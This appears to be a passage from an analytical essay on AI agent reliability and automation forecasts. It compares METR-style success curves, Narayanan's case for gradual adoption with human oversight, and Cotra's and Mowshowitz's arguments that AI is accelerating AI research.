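| Curve | Doublings from 50% to 99% | Months at 3.6 each | Months at seven each | Growth in horizon implied by OpenAI's rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half-life model | 6.1 | 22 | 43 | 1.9 times |
| Logistic, with a fivefold gap between the 50% and 80% horizons | 7.7 | 28 | 54 | 3.4 times |
| Weibull, with k = 0.6 | 10.2 | 37 | 71 | 2.9 times |

In METR's kind of curve, success changes slowly with task length, so a given rise in the success rate requires a larger rise in the horizon. With such a curve, real work at OpenAI therefore improved nearly as fast as the benchmark, but 99% reliability is further away.

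Each row also assumes that the curve keeps its shape as agents improve. METR expects horizons at higher success rates to follow a similar trend, because the 50% and 80% horizons have grown at similar rates. OpenAI's figures raise some doubt about this. A logistic curve through the two March rates gives a 50% horizon of 54 minutes and an 80% horizon of 13 minutes. A separate curve for October gives horizons of about 140 minutes and 17 minutes. If these estimates are right, agents became much better at tasks they used to fail, but only slightly more dependable on short ones. This fits Naam's claim of slow growth at 80%, but it rests on two points per curve and extrapolates far below both of them.

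The growth estimate could be too high or too low, because researchers may have delegated easier or harder tasks in October than in March. If the three-hour tasks were easier in October, and this caused half of the rise in the success rate, success on comparable tasks rose only to 34.5% and the half-life grew by a factor of 1.4. If they were harder, and the October agents would have completed 60% of the March tasks, the half-life grew by a factor of 2.9.

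An agent's measured success rate could stay at 80% for years even as the agent improves, because people tend to give better agents harder tasks. And no agent will complete 99% of requests if more than 1% of them are impossible or too vague to carry out.

### The case for gradual adoption

*AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, compares AI to electricity and the internet, which were transformative but, in the essay's sense, normal. Narayanan and Kapoor also worked on the Princeton study of agent reliability, but their case for gradual change doesn't depend on agents staying unreliable.

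In a September 2026 note on Anthropic's figures about its own automation, Narayanan distinguishes several things that people tend to confuse. Delegating a task is different from automating it, and automating every task in a process is different from automating the process itself. Speeding up the process does not guarantee faster progress, and faster progress is not the same as an intelligence explosion.

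His main precedent is software engineering. A year earlier, many people expected that once AI could write nearly all the code, output would explode and engineers would become obsolete. Many teams have since roughly reached that point, but they still need engineers. They ship somewhat faster, though the benefit to users is unclear. The deployment evidence largely supports his view. Demirer and colleagues found far more commits than releases, and at the company that ordered its engineers to double their output, pull requests per reviewer also doubled.

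Narayanan expects people to keep doing the work that falls between defined tasks, which is essential but hard to specify. An agent might process every refund for a broken kettle correctly without anyone noticing that the kettles all come from one supplier. A manager could make looking for such patterns a task too, but would have to think of it first. He therefore predicts no sudden change even when AI can do every task that somebody can define. He also welcomes the remaining human bottleneck, because it gives people enough points to oversee the process.

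Progress in research may be especially easy to overestimate. Narayanan points out that individual researchers have become more productive while science as a whole has slowed by most measures. AI could make the slowdown worse if researchers all use similar models and end up with similar ideas. A laboratory that measures progress by counting experiments might not notice the problem for years.

This view also explains why organisations may keep supervising agents that rarely fail. Air Canada had to pay for what its chatbot told a customer, and an employer that lets an agent issue refunds will likewise have to pay for the wrong ones. The fourth premise depends on how much those failures cost and who pays for them, neither of which changes with a longer horizon.

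But the precedent covers only a few years, and Narayanan concedes that it guarantees nothing. Companies can also remove human checks quickly when they seem to add little. Anthropic made automatic approval the default in Claude Code about six months after reporting how users approved actions by hand. If models' judgement keeps improving, they may also take over some of the work between the tasks.

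### The case for rapid change

Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, breaks the forecast of rapid AI progress into three claims: AI will soon automate most of the work of building better AI, the resulting feedback loop will quickly produce systems far more capable than people, and these systems will transform the world shortly afterwards. A sceptic can accept that AI is heading in this direction but doubt that each step will happen so soon.

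The first claim doesn't require agents reliable enough to handle a customer's money unsupervised, because research tolerates failure well. A laboratory can run ten versions of an experiment and keep only the one that improves the model, provided it can tell which one that is. The chance of at least one success in several attempts matters more here than the chance of succeeding every time. Naam's figure of 12 minutes at 80% success therefore matters little for this claim, since an agent that fails half the time may still speed up development of the next model.

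Based on METR's assessment, Cotra (2026) concludes in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that Anthropic appears to have crossed its own threshold for dramatic acceleration. The threshold is met when capabilities advance at twice the fastest rate sustained before AI contributed much, and AI is a plausible cause. If the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation reaches superintelligence within a year. Mowshowitz (2026) adds in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration, although Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks.

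"Twice as fast" is a claim about an index, so Lewis's objection applies to it as much as to Naam's ratio. The claim also depends on which models are included. Mowshowitz acknowledges that the public models alone could show a single jump, at Claude Mythos, rather than a lasting change of pace. Adding Anthropic's unreleased models makes the acceleration look continuous and raises the estimate from about 1.7 times to 1.9. Google found no significant acceleration in its own research, which may reflect a real difference between the companies or a difference in what they measured.

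*Six milestones for AI automation* (Cotra, 2026) separates speed from independence. In every major sector today, removing all the people would stop all production. Cotra uses "adequacy" for the point at which machines could first continue production without people, however badly. AI could greatly accelerate research before then, because people would still supply the judgement, checking and repairs.

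An unreliable agent can still save time. Suppose a researcher gives an agent a three-hour task that it completes 46% of the time. She spends half an hour checking the result and does the task herself if the agent has failed. This takes her 2.1 hours on average, a saving of 29%. If checking takes more than about an hour and 23 minutes, using the agent takes longer on average than doing the task herself. And if she fails to notice a third of the failures, 18% of her tasks will end with a wrong result that she thinks is correct.

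How much work agents save therefore depends on whether their results can be checked quickly and accurately. AI research has such checks for some questions, such as whether a change made training faster, but not for others, such as whether an evaluation measures anything useful. Agents could speed up a laboratory's research by the dates the AI Futures Project forecasts while a shop still had good reason to have someone approve its refunds, because the laboratory can discard failed experiments and wrong refunds are hard to recover.
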